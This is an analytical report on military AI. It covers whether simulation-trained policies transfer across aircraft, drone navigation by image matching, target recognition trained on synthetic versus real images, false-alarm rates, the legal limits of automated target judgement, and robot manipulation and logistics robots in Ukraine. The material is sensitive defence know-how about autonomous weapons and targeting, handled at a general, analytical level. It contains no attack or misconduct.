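Even in simulation, a policy can fail if the aircraft changes. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), released in August, tested this for combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles. The learned policy gives high-level commands, setting a new heading, height and speed and whether to fire. A conventional low-level controller turns those commands into movements of the throttle and control surfaces.

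Sun and Tan trained a policy only on a simulated F-16, then had it fly four other fighters against a fixed rule-based opponent, with 960 fights per fighter. The policy won 45.5% of its fights on average when each aircraft kept its own low-level controller, but only 13.2% when every aircraft used the F-16's controller.

| Aircraft flown by the F-16-trained policy | Wins with the aircraft's own controller | Wins with the F-16's controller |
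|---|---|---|
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The policy did better in the F-22 than in the F-16 it had trained on (52.8%), but lost every time with the wrong controller. Its tactical decisions were the same in both cases, so the failure came from the layer that carries them out.

Training on varied aircraft helped only a little with this problem. A second policy, trained on all five aircraft, had an overall win rate of 55.3% when each aircraft used a controller matched to it, but only 29.4% when they all used the F-16's controller. Randomising the aircraft during training did not remove the need to measure each one and tune its controls.

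The Delft and fixed-wing networks command motors and control surfaces directly, which makes them quick but ties them closely to one airframe. A layered design moves more easily to a new machine because its learned part does not control the hardware directly. An air force with several types of aircraft, or a drone maker that changes suppliers every few months, has good reason to prefer the layered design even if it is somewhat less agile.

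BVR Sim is only a simulator, and a simplified one. Its radar and missile models use publicly available figures, electronic warfare is incomplete, and the software chooses the target and the weapon. Sun and Tan could recover only the overall totals from the experiment, so nobody can check how much the results varied between training runs. The US Air Force has let learned policies fly a full-size jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A.

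### Driving and finding the way

A machine flying close to the ground must react to obstacles that no map includes. In just over 20 trials, the quadcopter of Huang and colleagues dodged balls and cubes thrown at 10 to 15 metres per second more than 90% of the time. It also followed a 20-metre path through a forest, half a metre above the ground. Both skills were learned in simulation and worked on the real machine, though at walking pace or over short distances.

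Driving off road is harder to simulate than flying. Tall grass may or may not hide a rock, and mud that supported one vehicle may trap the next. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on off-road driving through its RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). By DARPA's account, its two-ton vehicles drove more than 150 miles in Texas in late 2023 with nobody aboard, in over 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles each, at up to 30 miles an hour. DARPA also funded better off-road simulators, but the programme depended on repeated field experiments and data from real driving. RACER is therefore good evidence that machines can drive themselves across rough country, but weak evidence that they can learn to do so in a simulator.

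Over long distances, the main problem is keeping track of position. Satellite navigation does this well unless an opponent jams it. Motion sensors can take over for a while, but their errors grow with time, so the aircraft occasionally needs to correct its position using an outside reference. One way is to photograph the ground and match the picture to stored images with known coordinates.

AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, traces scene matching to the American Tomahawk cruise missile, which used a system called DSMAC (Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator) in the 1980s. The Russian Kh-101 cruise missile uses the same principle. Its guidance unit weighs about 20 kilograms and has a processor of a type used in desktop computers in the late 1980s.

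Navigating by matching camera images to stored ones now takes smaller and cheaper equipment. AIN reports that a module built around a credit-card-sized computer does this on Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones, and that the makers can move it to other weapons. AI also makes the matching more flexible, and a cheap drone can now have a function that once required a cruise missile. A camera still cannot find landmarks over open water or in thick fog, and snow can make a stored summer image useless.

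Image matching is enough for a weapon flying to fixed coordinates, but it solves a narrower problem than SIMA 2 does when navigating an unfamiliar game. The missile follows a planned route over ground that has already been photographed, and it doesn't have to choose where to go.

### Which skills have reached which stage

The skills range widely on the five-stage scale. For flight, knowing the drone's own position counts here as equivalent to knowing the target's, so a drone that relies on motion capture is at stage 2, and one that navigates by its own camera can reach stage 3.

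| Skill | Furthest stage | Main obstacle to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Racing through gates | 3 | Rivals do not interfere, and the best system cannot see them |
| Indoor pursuit of an evading drone | 2 | Motion capture and a simulated evader |
| Outdoor interception by a fixed-wing aircraft | 3, on three disputable successes | Slow target, no countermeasures, and a person to aim the interceptor |
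| Tactics beyond visual range in BVR Sim | 1 | No real aircraft |
| Off-road driving | 3, with much real-world training | No opponent |
| Long-range navigation by matching images | 5, without learning to fly in a simulator | Already in combat use |

The rating for racing is the most debatable. The opponents could fly as they liked and an outside organisation ran the event, both features of stage 4. But a racer wins by flying the course quickly, and the rules did not reward the human pilots for blocking the drone, blinding its camera or moving a gate. A stage 4 test of flying would need an opponent who gains from making the drone crash.

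Image matching, the only skill at stage 5, owes the least to game-playing methods. Engineers designed it decades before anyone trained a policy to race, and it works because planners can prepare the route in advance. Learned policies have an advantage when nobody can plan the movement beforehand, as in a chase. In those cases, the weakest skill has usually been finding and following the target. The fixed-wing aircraft, for example, flew after a bird, although it could also fly to a point in the sky that software had marked.

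## How well does target recognition work outside the data it was trained on?

The interceptor that chased what may have been a bird had a fairly simple recognition task, telling an aircraft from everything else in a mostly empty sky. Weapons used against ground targets have to do much more, although people call both tasks "recognition".

### Noticing, classing, identifying, judging

Suppose a drone's camera passes over a dark shape on a farm track. A person or software may have to answer four questions about the shape.

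| Task | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Is something there? | Contrast with the background |
| Classing | Is it a vehicle, a person or a cow? | Overall shape and size |
| Identifying | Which type is it, and whose? | Fine detail, markings, position, reports from other units |
| Judging | May it be attacked, here and now? | What the people are doing, who else is nearby, the orders and the law |

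Each task needs more detail or context than the one above it. A few pixels can be enough to notice the shape, while telling one tank from another may require a clear view of the turret and wheels. Even when the type is correct, the vehicle could belong to either side, because Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks.

Deciding whether a target may lawfully be attacked takes more than recognizing it in a picture. Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians nearby against the military advantage. A picture can help with these decisions, but it can't show the orders or what happened an hour earlier.

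Most published tests measure only whether a system can detect an object and assign it to a class. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a benchmark of combat-style drone videos with three classes: heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks. A tank and a rocket launcher share a class, and nothing indicates which army owns either. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues merged civilian cars and battle tanks into one "vehicle" class so that they could test models trained on civilian images. They point out that a human operator would then have to assess the threat.

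### Why images transfer worse than flying

A flight simulator has to get a few dozen numbers roughly right, whereas a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.2 million, each of which depends on the light, the weather, the object's surface, the background and the camera. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, attribute the gap between synthetic and real images to differences in all these factors.

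A drone that drifts slightly off course can also steer back, but software that mistakes a tractor for a tank can't correct itself the same way, because the next frame shows the same tractor from nearly the same angle.

Neural networks also pick up any cue that separates the training images, whether or not it appears in other images. If a renderer draws vehicles with slightly cleaner edges than their surroundings, a network can learn to rely on clean edges. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts may explain why adding a few real photographs to the training data helps so much, since the false cue fails on them and training moves the network away from it.

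Domain randomisation works for images too, and several experiments in the review found that extra variety helped more than extra realism. But nobody can list everything that might appear behind a vehicle, the way an engineer can write down a plausible range for a drone's weight. Hofmeijer and colleagues think the gap may never close fully for this reason. The racing drones avoided much of the problem because their control networks received a position estimate instead of the picture. Target recognition can't avoid it this way because its task is to interpret the picture.

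### Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

Developers still want synthetic images because real ones are scarce and slow to label. According to *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026), labeling every pixel of one aerial image can take about two hours, whereas a simulator generates the labels automatically. The same paper notes that models trained on SynDrone, a set of 14,000 simulated drone views, perform significantly worse on real images.

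Target recognition software is usually scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the software finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The software draws a box around each object. In the lenient version, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. The strict version averages the scores obtained as that required overlap is raised from 50% to 95%.

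The clearest comparison comes from Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*. They collected 959 colour photographs of 15 military vehicle types from the web and set 449 aside for testing. They trained the same detector on different mixtures of real photographs, images rendered from 3D models, and AI-generated images. The table gives the lenient scores.

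| Training images | With 8 real photos per type | With 24 real photos per type |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| AI-generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Training on the 2,250 rendered images alone produced less than a third of the score that training on 360 real photographs did. Adding the rendered images to the real photographs raised the score by 15 points when the team had eight photographs of each type and by five points when it had 24. The "AI-generated only" row also depends on real photographs, because the team used the same photographs to adapt the image generator.

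The real-only scores slightly overstate how well the detector works, because the training and test photographs came from the same web collection and mostly show vehicles close up. The score of 83.1 therefore measures performance on images similar to the training set, not on images such as drone footage in fog.

Thermal images show a similar pattern. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, trained detectors to find small drones from the ground, using 20,000 synthetic scenes and 100 real images. Training on the real images alone worked better than training on the synthetic scenes alone for every model except Faster R-CNN, an older design. Training on the synthetic scenes and then on the real images worked better than either. With both, the best model reached 71.3 on the strict score, and Faster R-CNN reached 35.2, up from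 1.2 with real images alone.

Liiv and colleagues also found that sharp hot-to-cold edges varied more than four times as much in real images as in synthetic ones, as real drones heat up unevenly. Thermal cameras stretch contrast automatically, in ways that vary by camera model, so the same drone can look different through two cameras.

Training only on synthetic images has worked best for radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from pulses sent by a moving antenna, usually on an aircraft or satellite, and works at night and through cloud. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify ten vehicle types from 21,600 simulated images, then tested them on real images from MSTAR, a public collection dating from the 1990s. Accuracy was 86%, and rose to 87% after the team varied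 the roughness of the simulated ground. It fell to 78% when they left out radar reflections between the vehicle and the ground. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), most of the same group had already reached almost 88% by pooling images from two simulators with different simplifications.

Neither radar paper reports how the same networks score when trained only on real images. The closest figure for training on a mix of real and simulated data is almost 95%, from earlier methods that used real measurements to make simulated images more realistic. Those methods don't help if nobody has measured the enemy vehicle.

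The 87% cannot be compared directly with the 26.6 for rendered colour images. Each radar test image contains exactly one vehicle from a list of ten, so the network never has to find it or answer "none of these". A radar image also depends heavily on the shape of the metal, which a simulator can compute, and much less on paint and daylight. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger radar collection, argues that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that the problem is solved. Results on a second public collection support that. A different team had trained on synthetic images and scored almost 95%, but the score dropped to 66% when Camus and others made the setup slightly less favourable.

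Newer generators may narrow the gap for video. *WorldUAV* (November 2026) describes software that adds generated drones to real video backgrounds. Its images were better training data than an older synthetic set, but combining them with real images again produced the best detector, with the highest average precision and the lowest rates of misses and false detections.

Synthetic images are also risky as a test. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, ran the same detectors on real and synthetic drone views. In the road debris test, all four detectors scored lower on the synthetic images, but the best one stayed the best. In the traffic test, four other detectors all scored higher on the synthetic images, a different detector came first, and three of the six pairwise rankings reversed. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since they did not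 estimate the uncertainty for the traffic test. Across five kinds of scene, the synthetic images also had too few small targets, which are the hardest to detect.

### New places and poor views

Training on real images does not guarantee success either. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand, or in a large public collection, and tested them on photographs of Utah. Scores on the lenient measure ranged from 50 to 71. The change was mild, since the objects were of the same kind and at the same scale, and no one was trying to conceal them. Detectors that work from a word such as "car" instead of training examples scored only 9 to 18.

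Fang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by generating artificial images of Utah, which raised every detector's score to between 67 and 76. The method needed real photographs of Utah and labels showing which ones contained a car, but not where the cars were. An army could do the same for a new region after photographing it from the air.

The test by Liezenga and colleagues is closer to battlefield conditions. They used 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, filmed in mild, sometimes rainy weather in France and in snow in Norway, with trees hiding some of the objects. None of the detectors had trained on these images or on any military dataset. The best overall score was 29.3 on the lenient measure. No model scored above 10 on the strict measure for small objects filmed from the air.

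Those figures somewhat understate how well the detectors would work in use. In some cases the software found the tank but drew a box that left out the gun barrel, which lowered the score but would hardly matter to a soldier. Extra training on civilian drone photographs of Chinese cities raised one model's score on images taken from the air from 17.5 to 27.1, but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential.

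Small objects are a problem mainly because even a large target covers few pixels at a distance. In a 640-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 7-metre-long tank seen from the side spans about 39 pixels at 100 metres and about eight at 500 metres. The benchmark counts anything under 32 by 32 pixels as small. A zoom lens helps, but it narrows the view, so searching the same ground takes longer.

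Darkness, weather and smoke reduce the information further. Thermal cameras work at night, but they usually have lower resolution, and a vehicle that has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings is almost invisible to them. Ordinary smoke blocks visible light, and some military smoke blocks thermal cameras too. Radar is least affected by bad weather, but its images look nothing like photographs, so a network trained on one sensor is of little use on another.

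Price limits how well small drones can overcome these problems. Small attack drones in Ukraine cost roughly $200 to $1,000 on average, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), and developers add recognition by attaching a module with a chip and sometimes a camera. Larger models did better in the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, but a cheap chip can run only a small model fast enough to be useful. These limits apply even when the enemy uses no camouflage or decoys.

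### Rare targets and false alarms

When targets are rare, most alarms can be false even if error rates are low. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, 50 of which are targets. It finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 45 real targets and about 100 other objects, so about 31% of its alarms are correct.

In general, let p be the share of objects that are targets, r the share of targets the software finds, and f the share of other objects it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

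rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In the example, one object in 200 is a target (p = 0.005). If half of the objects were targets, about 99% of the same software's alarms would be correct. In many test sets, the share of targets is much closer to one half than to one in 200. All 3,000 thermal test images that Liiv and colleagues used contained a drone, and the set included no bird images, so there was no way to tell from this test how the detectors would respond to an empty sky or to birds.

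For 95% of the alarms to be real at p = 0.005, the software could flag only about one harmless object in 4,200, roughly 40 times fewer than in the example. A second look helps less than it could because its errors usually aren't independent of those in the first. If they were, requiring both looks to agree would leave about 40 real targets and one false alarm. But a burnt-out tank that looked like a working tank in one frame still looks like one in the next. A second sensor helps more, since a wreck that has been cold for a week looks different on a thermal camera.

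If only 31% of alarms are correct, the software's usefulness depends on what happens after an alarm. A person who checks 145 alarms instead of 10,000 objects saves a lot of time, but a weapon that attacked on every alarm would hit about two wrong objects for each right one. Ukraine uses recognition software mainly to flag objects for people to check. The Vezha tool scans roughly 50,000 drone video streams and helps Ukrainian forces detect thousands of potential targets each month, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Software that detects and classifies objects for a person to check is at stage 5 of the five-stage scale, but that rating is weak evidence of how well it would perform without the person.

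### What combat footage adds

The war in Ukraine has produced far more real drone video than any earlier conflict. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022. In March 2026, Ukraine began letting eligible allies train models on its battlefield data (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026). Developers send their training code to a secure platform and cannot copy the footage.

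A commercial collection followed in June, when Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced more than 500,000 hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The labels cover objects seen from the air, vehicle classes and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can access the collection. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, said the footage includes "every weather condition, every terrain type" and scenarios that a simulation cannot reproduce, but he did not disclose where it came from.

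Kant is right about the main advantage of real footage, which contains the mud, blur, bad compression and half-hidden vehicles that renderers leave out. Even 100 real images made a large difference in the thermal experiment. But much of the 500,000 hours is repetitive. At 25 frames a second, it contains 45 billion frames, most of them nearly identical to the frame before. The number of different vehicles, seasons and places matters more, and DefenseScoop doesn't report those figures.

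The footage comes from one country, so the claim about every terrain type cannot be literally true. It has no jungle, no high desert and probably few of the vehicles that China or Iran would use. Footage is not always reusable even within Ukraine. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says that developers often build datasets for one sector of the front and one type of drone. A reconnaissance drone sees targets from higher up and further away than a small attack drone does, so video from one may be poor training data for the other. The type of camera also matters. A person still chooses the target for the drones Bondar describes, so a better hit rate would not show that the software can recognise targets on its own.

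Footage also goes out of date. An army that fits cages over its tanks or starts moving supplies on motorcycles changes what a target looks like within weeks. Ukraine can respond quickly because it receives new video every day. A peacetime army that bought the 2026 collection for a future war would not have daily new video at the start of that war, when it would probably need it most.

### Will more data solve recognition?

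Target recognition may be easier to adapt to new vehicles than its scores on unfamiliar images suggest. Adding eight real photographs per vehicle type to the rendered training images raised the score of Fokkinga and colleagues' detector from 26.6 to 77.8, and adding 24 raised it to 87.9. A new vehicle type may therefore need only dozens of good photographs and a few days of work. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite evidence that larger and more varied training sets improve image models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. As millions of hours of video accumulate, software seems likely to become reliable at detecting and classifying vehicles in any theatre that armies have filmed heavily, and fairly good at identifying the exact type.

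The argument that more data won't solve the problem applies to judgments about what a target is, especially whether a person is a civilian or a fighter. Suppose 100 men in similar clothes cross a field, each carrying something long, and their images are indistinguishable. If 70 are fighters and 30 are farmers with tools, no classifier that uses only those images can be right more than 70% of the time, and it would reach 70% by labeling everyone a fighter. More training video helps a classifier extract the information in an image, but these images don't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

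Training also needs correct labels. Someone who looks at a clear photograph can usually tell whether it shows a T-72, but often nobody can say afterwards whether a man killed in a field was a fighter, and the people most likely to label him are on the side that fired. A model trained on such labels would reproduce soldiers' decisions, including the mistaken ones, and it would score well on tests because the test data would contain the same mistakes.

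Supporters of automation can reply that people also do badly with ambiguous pictures. The people watching the interceptor's video feed misidentified its target along with the software. Software could also use hours of video of the same house, intercepted radio traffic and reports from nearby units to separate cases that a single frame cannot. This is a fair argument, but it requires a system that combines many sources over time, which a better camera module on a small drone would not provide. None of the experiments described here tested judgment by either people or software.

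The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because some missions require much more judgement than others. An attack drone flying toward a city at night is almost certainly hostile and carries no civilians. On a stretch of front that civilians left years ago, the main question about a moving armoured vehicle on the enemy's side is whether its crew is surrendering. In an occupied town, almost every person and most vehicles need a judgement. Commanders can make recognition easier by limiting where and when a weapon may search, and this will probably protect civilians more than training on another million hours of video.

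## Can general-purpose agents handle physical objects?

Even if a drone's software recognised every target correctly, someone would still have to change its battery. Of the six functions in a combat mission, "return or resupply" most often requires handling objects. Soldiers load ammunition, repair vehicles, clear unexploded bombs and carry the wounded. The U.S. Army's *Army Seeks Novel Autonomous Ground and Launched Effects Solutions* describes a contest, opened in December 2025, that asked companies for machines that could place obstacles, distribute supplies or evacuate casualties. An army whose agents could fly and shoot but not handle objects would still have to keep people within reach of enemy drones.

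Some of these jobs are mostly driving. Carrying a crate for ten kilometres, for example, requires manipulation (moving or changing objects by touching them) only during loading and unloading.

### Why contact is hard to simulate

Small errors in a flight simulator usually cause small errors in flight. With contact, a slightly wrong force can decide whether a robot holds an object or drops it. Suppose a gripper lifts a 2-kilogram battery by squeezing it between two fingers. Friction at each finger can support at most μN, where N is the force of the squeeze and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the two surfaces grip. The battery weighs about 20 newtons, so it stays put only if

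2μN ≥ 20

If the friction coefficient μ is 0.5 in the simulator, a policy can learn to squeeze with 25 newtons and never drop the battery. A film of wet mud might halve μ, and the same squeeze would then support only 12.5 newtons, so the battery would fall. By contrast, the simulated drone whose hover throttle was wrong by 20% settled at the wrong height but kept flying. Engineers can randomise friction in training, but a policy that squeezes hard enough for the slipperiest case may crack a plastic connector.

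Soft objects are even harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a cable or strap can bend anywhere along its length, so a simulator has to approximate it with many small pieces, each with an estimated stiffness.

The gripper also tends to hide the point of contact from the camera, so the robot needs a sense of touch. *FM-VLA* (2026) describes a model with a memory of measured forces. One test required the robot to tap an object until it had clicked exactly one, two or three times, though a camera image can look almost the same before and after a click. Another required it to wipe a bowl for a set number of strokes without losing contact.

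### Why recordings of robot actions are scarce

Lumine 2 could learn from games that players had recorded, but ordinary life doesn't produce recordings of robot actions. A video of a mechanic changing a wheel shows where her hands go but not how hard they press, and a two-fingered gripper could not copy their movements exactly.

Developers therefore often have a person steer a real robot through the task while a computer records every movement. An hour of recording takes at least an hour of work, and someone must put the objects back after each attempt, whereas a simulator resets instantly. In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a November review of how agents might move from virtual to real worlds, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) note that the cost of such demonstrations has led some researchers to train robots on video instead, despite the information video leaves out.

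### How vision-language-action models work

The most common way to make do with few robot recordings is to start with a general vision-language model, which has already been trained on images and text, and train it further on those recordings. Each training example pairs a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", with the movement the human operator made next, and the model learns to predict that movement. The resulting vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs control commands.

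A language model produces tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its tokens must be converted into numbers to control a robot. *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. It represents each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It scales each number to between −1 and 1, divides that range into equal intervals and assigns each interval to a rarely used token. With 256 intervals, a common choice, and a range that represents ten centimetres of travel, each interval covers about 0.4 millimetres.

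Other models, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, add an "action head", a separate network that starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a smooth series of movements that suits the image and the instruction. It produces movements in batches, so the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next batch. Many systems also run at two speeds. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, the part that interprets the scene runs 10 times a second and the part that moves the motors runs 120 times, according to *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots directed by general-purpose models.

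### Success rates and how much they prove

The best results on real robots come after training on the exact task. *LM-X* (2026) compared three vision-language-action models on seven tasks, including inserting a part precisely and arranging tableware, using four types of robot that were rare or absent in the models' general training. Each model was first trained on the same demonstrations of each task. On the one robot that was entirely new to it, the LM-X model succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80%), compared with 29 of 40 (72.5%) for GR00T N1.7.

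| Test | Size per model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven real-robot tasks, after training on each | 140 attempts | LM-X 73.5%, GR00T N1.7 50.7%, π0.5 36.4% |
| Two simulated gift-box tasks in unseen arrangements, after 1,000 demonstrations | 1,000 attempts | π0.5 59%, a plain vision-language model 56% |
| The RoboDojo benchmark, simulated | 42 tasks | GPT-6 Astra 22.5%, DM0.5 19.3%, π0.5 6.9% |

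The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table is not a ranking. But π0.5 appears in all three rows, and its score ranges from 59% on two tasks it had practised to about 7% across a broad set of tasks.

Tests in unfamiliar rooms or with unfamiliar objects are closer to what a robot would face in war, but researchers run very few attempts of this kind. *H-VLA* (2026) gave each of its three main models 78 attempts in unfamiliar scenes or with unfamiliar objects, spread over three two-armed tasks such as lifting a pot, and did not test the other two models in its comparison under these conditions. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) typically used 10 to 20 attempts per configuration. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) used only ten for each task and setting, but the person judging them did not know which model was running, and a partly finished task counted as a failure.

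Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate on a task. A robot that succeeds in seven of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Such tests are adequate for deciding which research model to develop further, but an army would need hundreds or thousands of attempts before it let a robot handle live ammunition.

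The real-robot results reach stage 3 of the five-stage scale at best. The robots used their own cameras in settings the testers arranged, and nobody tried to stop them.

### Do skills from games and software carry over?

The most direct test of whether general-purpose agents can handle physical objects is Aggarwal and Welleck's *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026). A computer-use agent is a general model that operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote programs that show a physical scene in a window, with controls for moving around and selecting things. They entered the same agent, built on Google's Gemini Flash models, in four contests at a 2026 computer-vision conference.

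| Contest | Task | Where the scene came from | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a room to touch, such as a drawer handle | 3D laser scans | 1st |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the moving objects that a sentence describes | Recorded video | 2nd |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | Panoramic images | 3rd |
| VLNVerse | Follow written directions to a place | Simulator | 6th |

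No contest used a real robot or required the agent to grip or push anything. Each operation also finished before the next began, so the agent never had to keep up with a changing scene. Still, a general agent with no contest-specific tuning beat many specialised entries at finding its way and pointing at the right object. In VLNVerse it ended within three metres of the target in 87% of runs, against 91% for the best entry. Marking the part of an object to touch was much harder. The agent won with a score of about 26 out of 100 when its mark had to overlap the true region by at least 50%, and the best rival scored about 21. When the required overlap was 25%, the scores were 36.5 and 26.5.

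Aggarwal and Welleck predict that robotics will converge on the same general models that write code and operate computers. In their gift-box experiment, they trained a plain vision-language model to write robot movements as ordinary text, with no action head, and it nearly matched the specialised robot model π0.5. This suggests that specialised robot architecture may be unnecessary. It does not show that skill with software transfers to handling objects, because both models learned from the same 1,000 demonstrations. Aggarwal and Welleck also note that writing commands as text would be slower for a humanoid, which has many more motors than two robot arms.

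*OmniActor* suggests that understanding a scene carries over between software tasks and robot tasks, but that acting in it has to be learned separately for each. Yang and colleagues first trained one model on both kinds of task, and it did worse than models trained on one kind alone. The two kinds of data pushed the model's parameters in similar directions in the early layers, which process the image and the instruction, but in conflicting directions in the later layers, which produce the action. A version that shared the early layers and kept separate later ones beat the specialized models at both kinds of task.

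Dong and colleagues divide robot control by language models into three levels. At first, models only chose among ready-made skills, and later they wrote programs that computed the movements. In 2026, evaluators found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could work at the third level, issuing low-level movement commands directly, without further training. GPT-6 Astra scored only 22.5% on RoboDojo, but it beat models built specifically for robots.

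This skill may or may not have carried over from software and virtual worlds, such as the games SIMA 2 plays. Dong and colleagues point out that the evaluations don't show whether the models were trained on robot data. They also find that handling objects still trails the models' other abilities. Consistent with this, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 93% of 100 episodes on a benchmark of following spoken-style directions through buildings.

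Results depend heavily on the software around the model. In a different set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.6% on RoboDojo when it worked alone, 5.8% when it gave instructions for π0.5 to carry out, and 23.6% when it corrected each movement that π0.5 proposed. In a separate study of 20 tasks, with three attempts at each, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time alone and 96.7% when it reviewed another model's movements, but each task took 10.5 minutes alone and 14.8 minutes with review.

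Such delays and the cost of running large models would limit their use in the field. Qin and colleagues describe a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 239 set-ups for a robot from the company Dexmate. It succeeded in 6.3% of them with one control program, at about $43 a task or roughly $690 per success, and in 12.1% with another, at about $57 a task or roughly $470 per success.

An agent that works well on one robot may struggle on another. Qin and colleagues give the example of reaching a location, which takes different actions from a wheeled robot, a humanoid and a drone because their sensors, controls and physical limits differ. General strategies, such as looking again when information is missing or checking why a grasp failed, should still work on a new robot. Movement commands often do not transfer, as when an F-16's controller failed in a simulated F-22.

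Some assumptions that hold in software also fail on real hardware. The agent may request a grasp beyond the robot's reach or act on an outdated picture. Sending a stop command does not guarantee that the robot has stopped. Qin and colleagues recommend that the robot confirm its actual state before the agent plans again, which adds further delay.

### What military robots carry, and who drives them

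Armies have avoided most of these problems by leaving the skilled work to people. Bomb-disposal robots are the oldest example. In 2018, companies were competing for a US Army contract worth almost $500 million for 3,000 backpack-sized robots that could defuse bombs and scout, according to The Star's *US Army looks for a few good robots, sparks industry battle* (2018). An operator steers the arm of such a robot by video from a safe distance.

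Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026). The government wants robots to handle all frontline logistics (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics*, 2026). In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, supply and evacuation make up about 95% of ground-robot tasks, and armed robots account for about 2% (Bidochko, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026).

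The robots typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026). People usually drive them by remote control, and soldiers load and unload them. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons a month by January 2026, up from 30 a year earlier. At typical loads, that is 1,000 to 1,500 trips a month.

Evacuation works the same way. A wounded soldier climbs onto the robot, or comrades lift him on, and a driver brings him back. Bidochko describes a robot that travelled about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a route too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. The trip took over 12 hours, and the casualty survived even though a drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications. In another case, Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch a trapped soldier before a seventh brought him out. The robots cannot manipulate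 objects, but they are useful because losing one does not cause another casualty.

This use is regular and in combat, but the software doesn't earn a stage 5 rating because people do the driving and the handling. The US Army is trying to automate the driving first. In August 2025 it awarded about $15.5 million to three companies, including Scout AI, to fit infantry vehicles with self-driving software for soldiers to evaluate (John 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck 2026) reported in December that the Army also planned to test supply-hauling robots at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, as part of its Arctic preparations.

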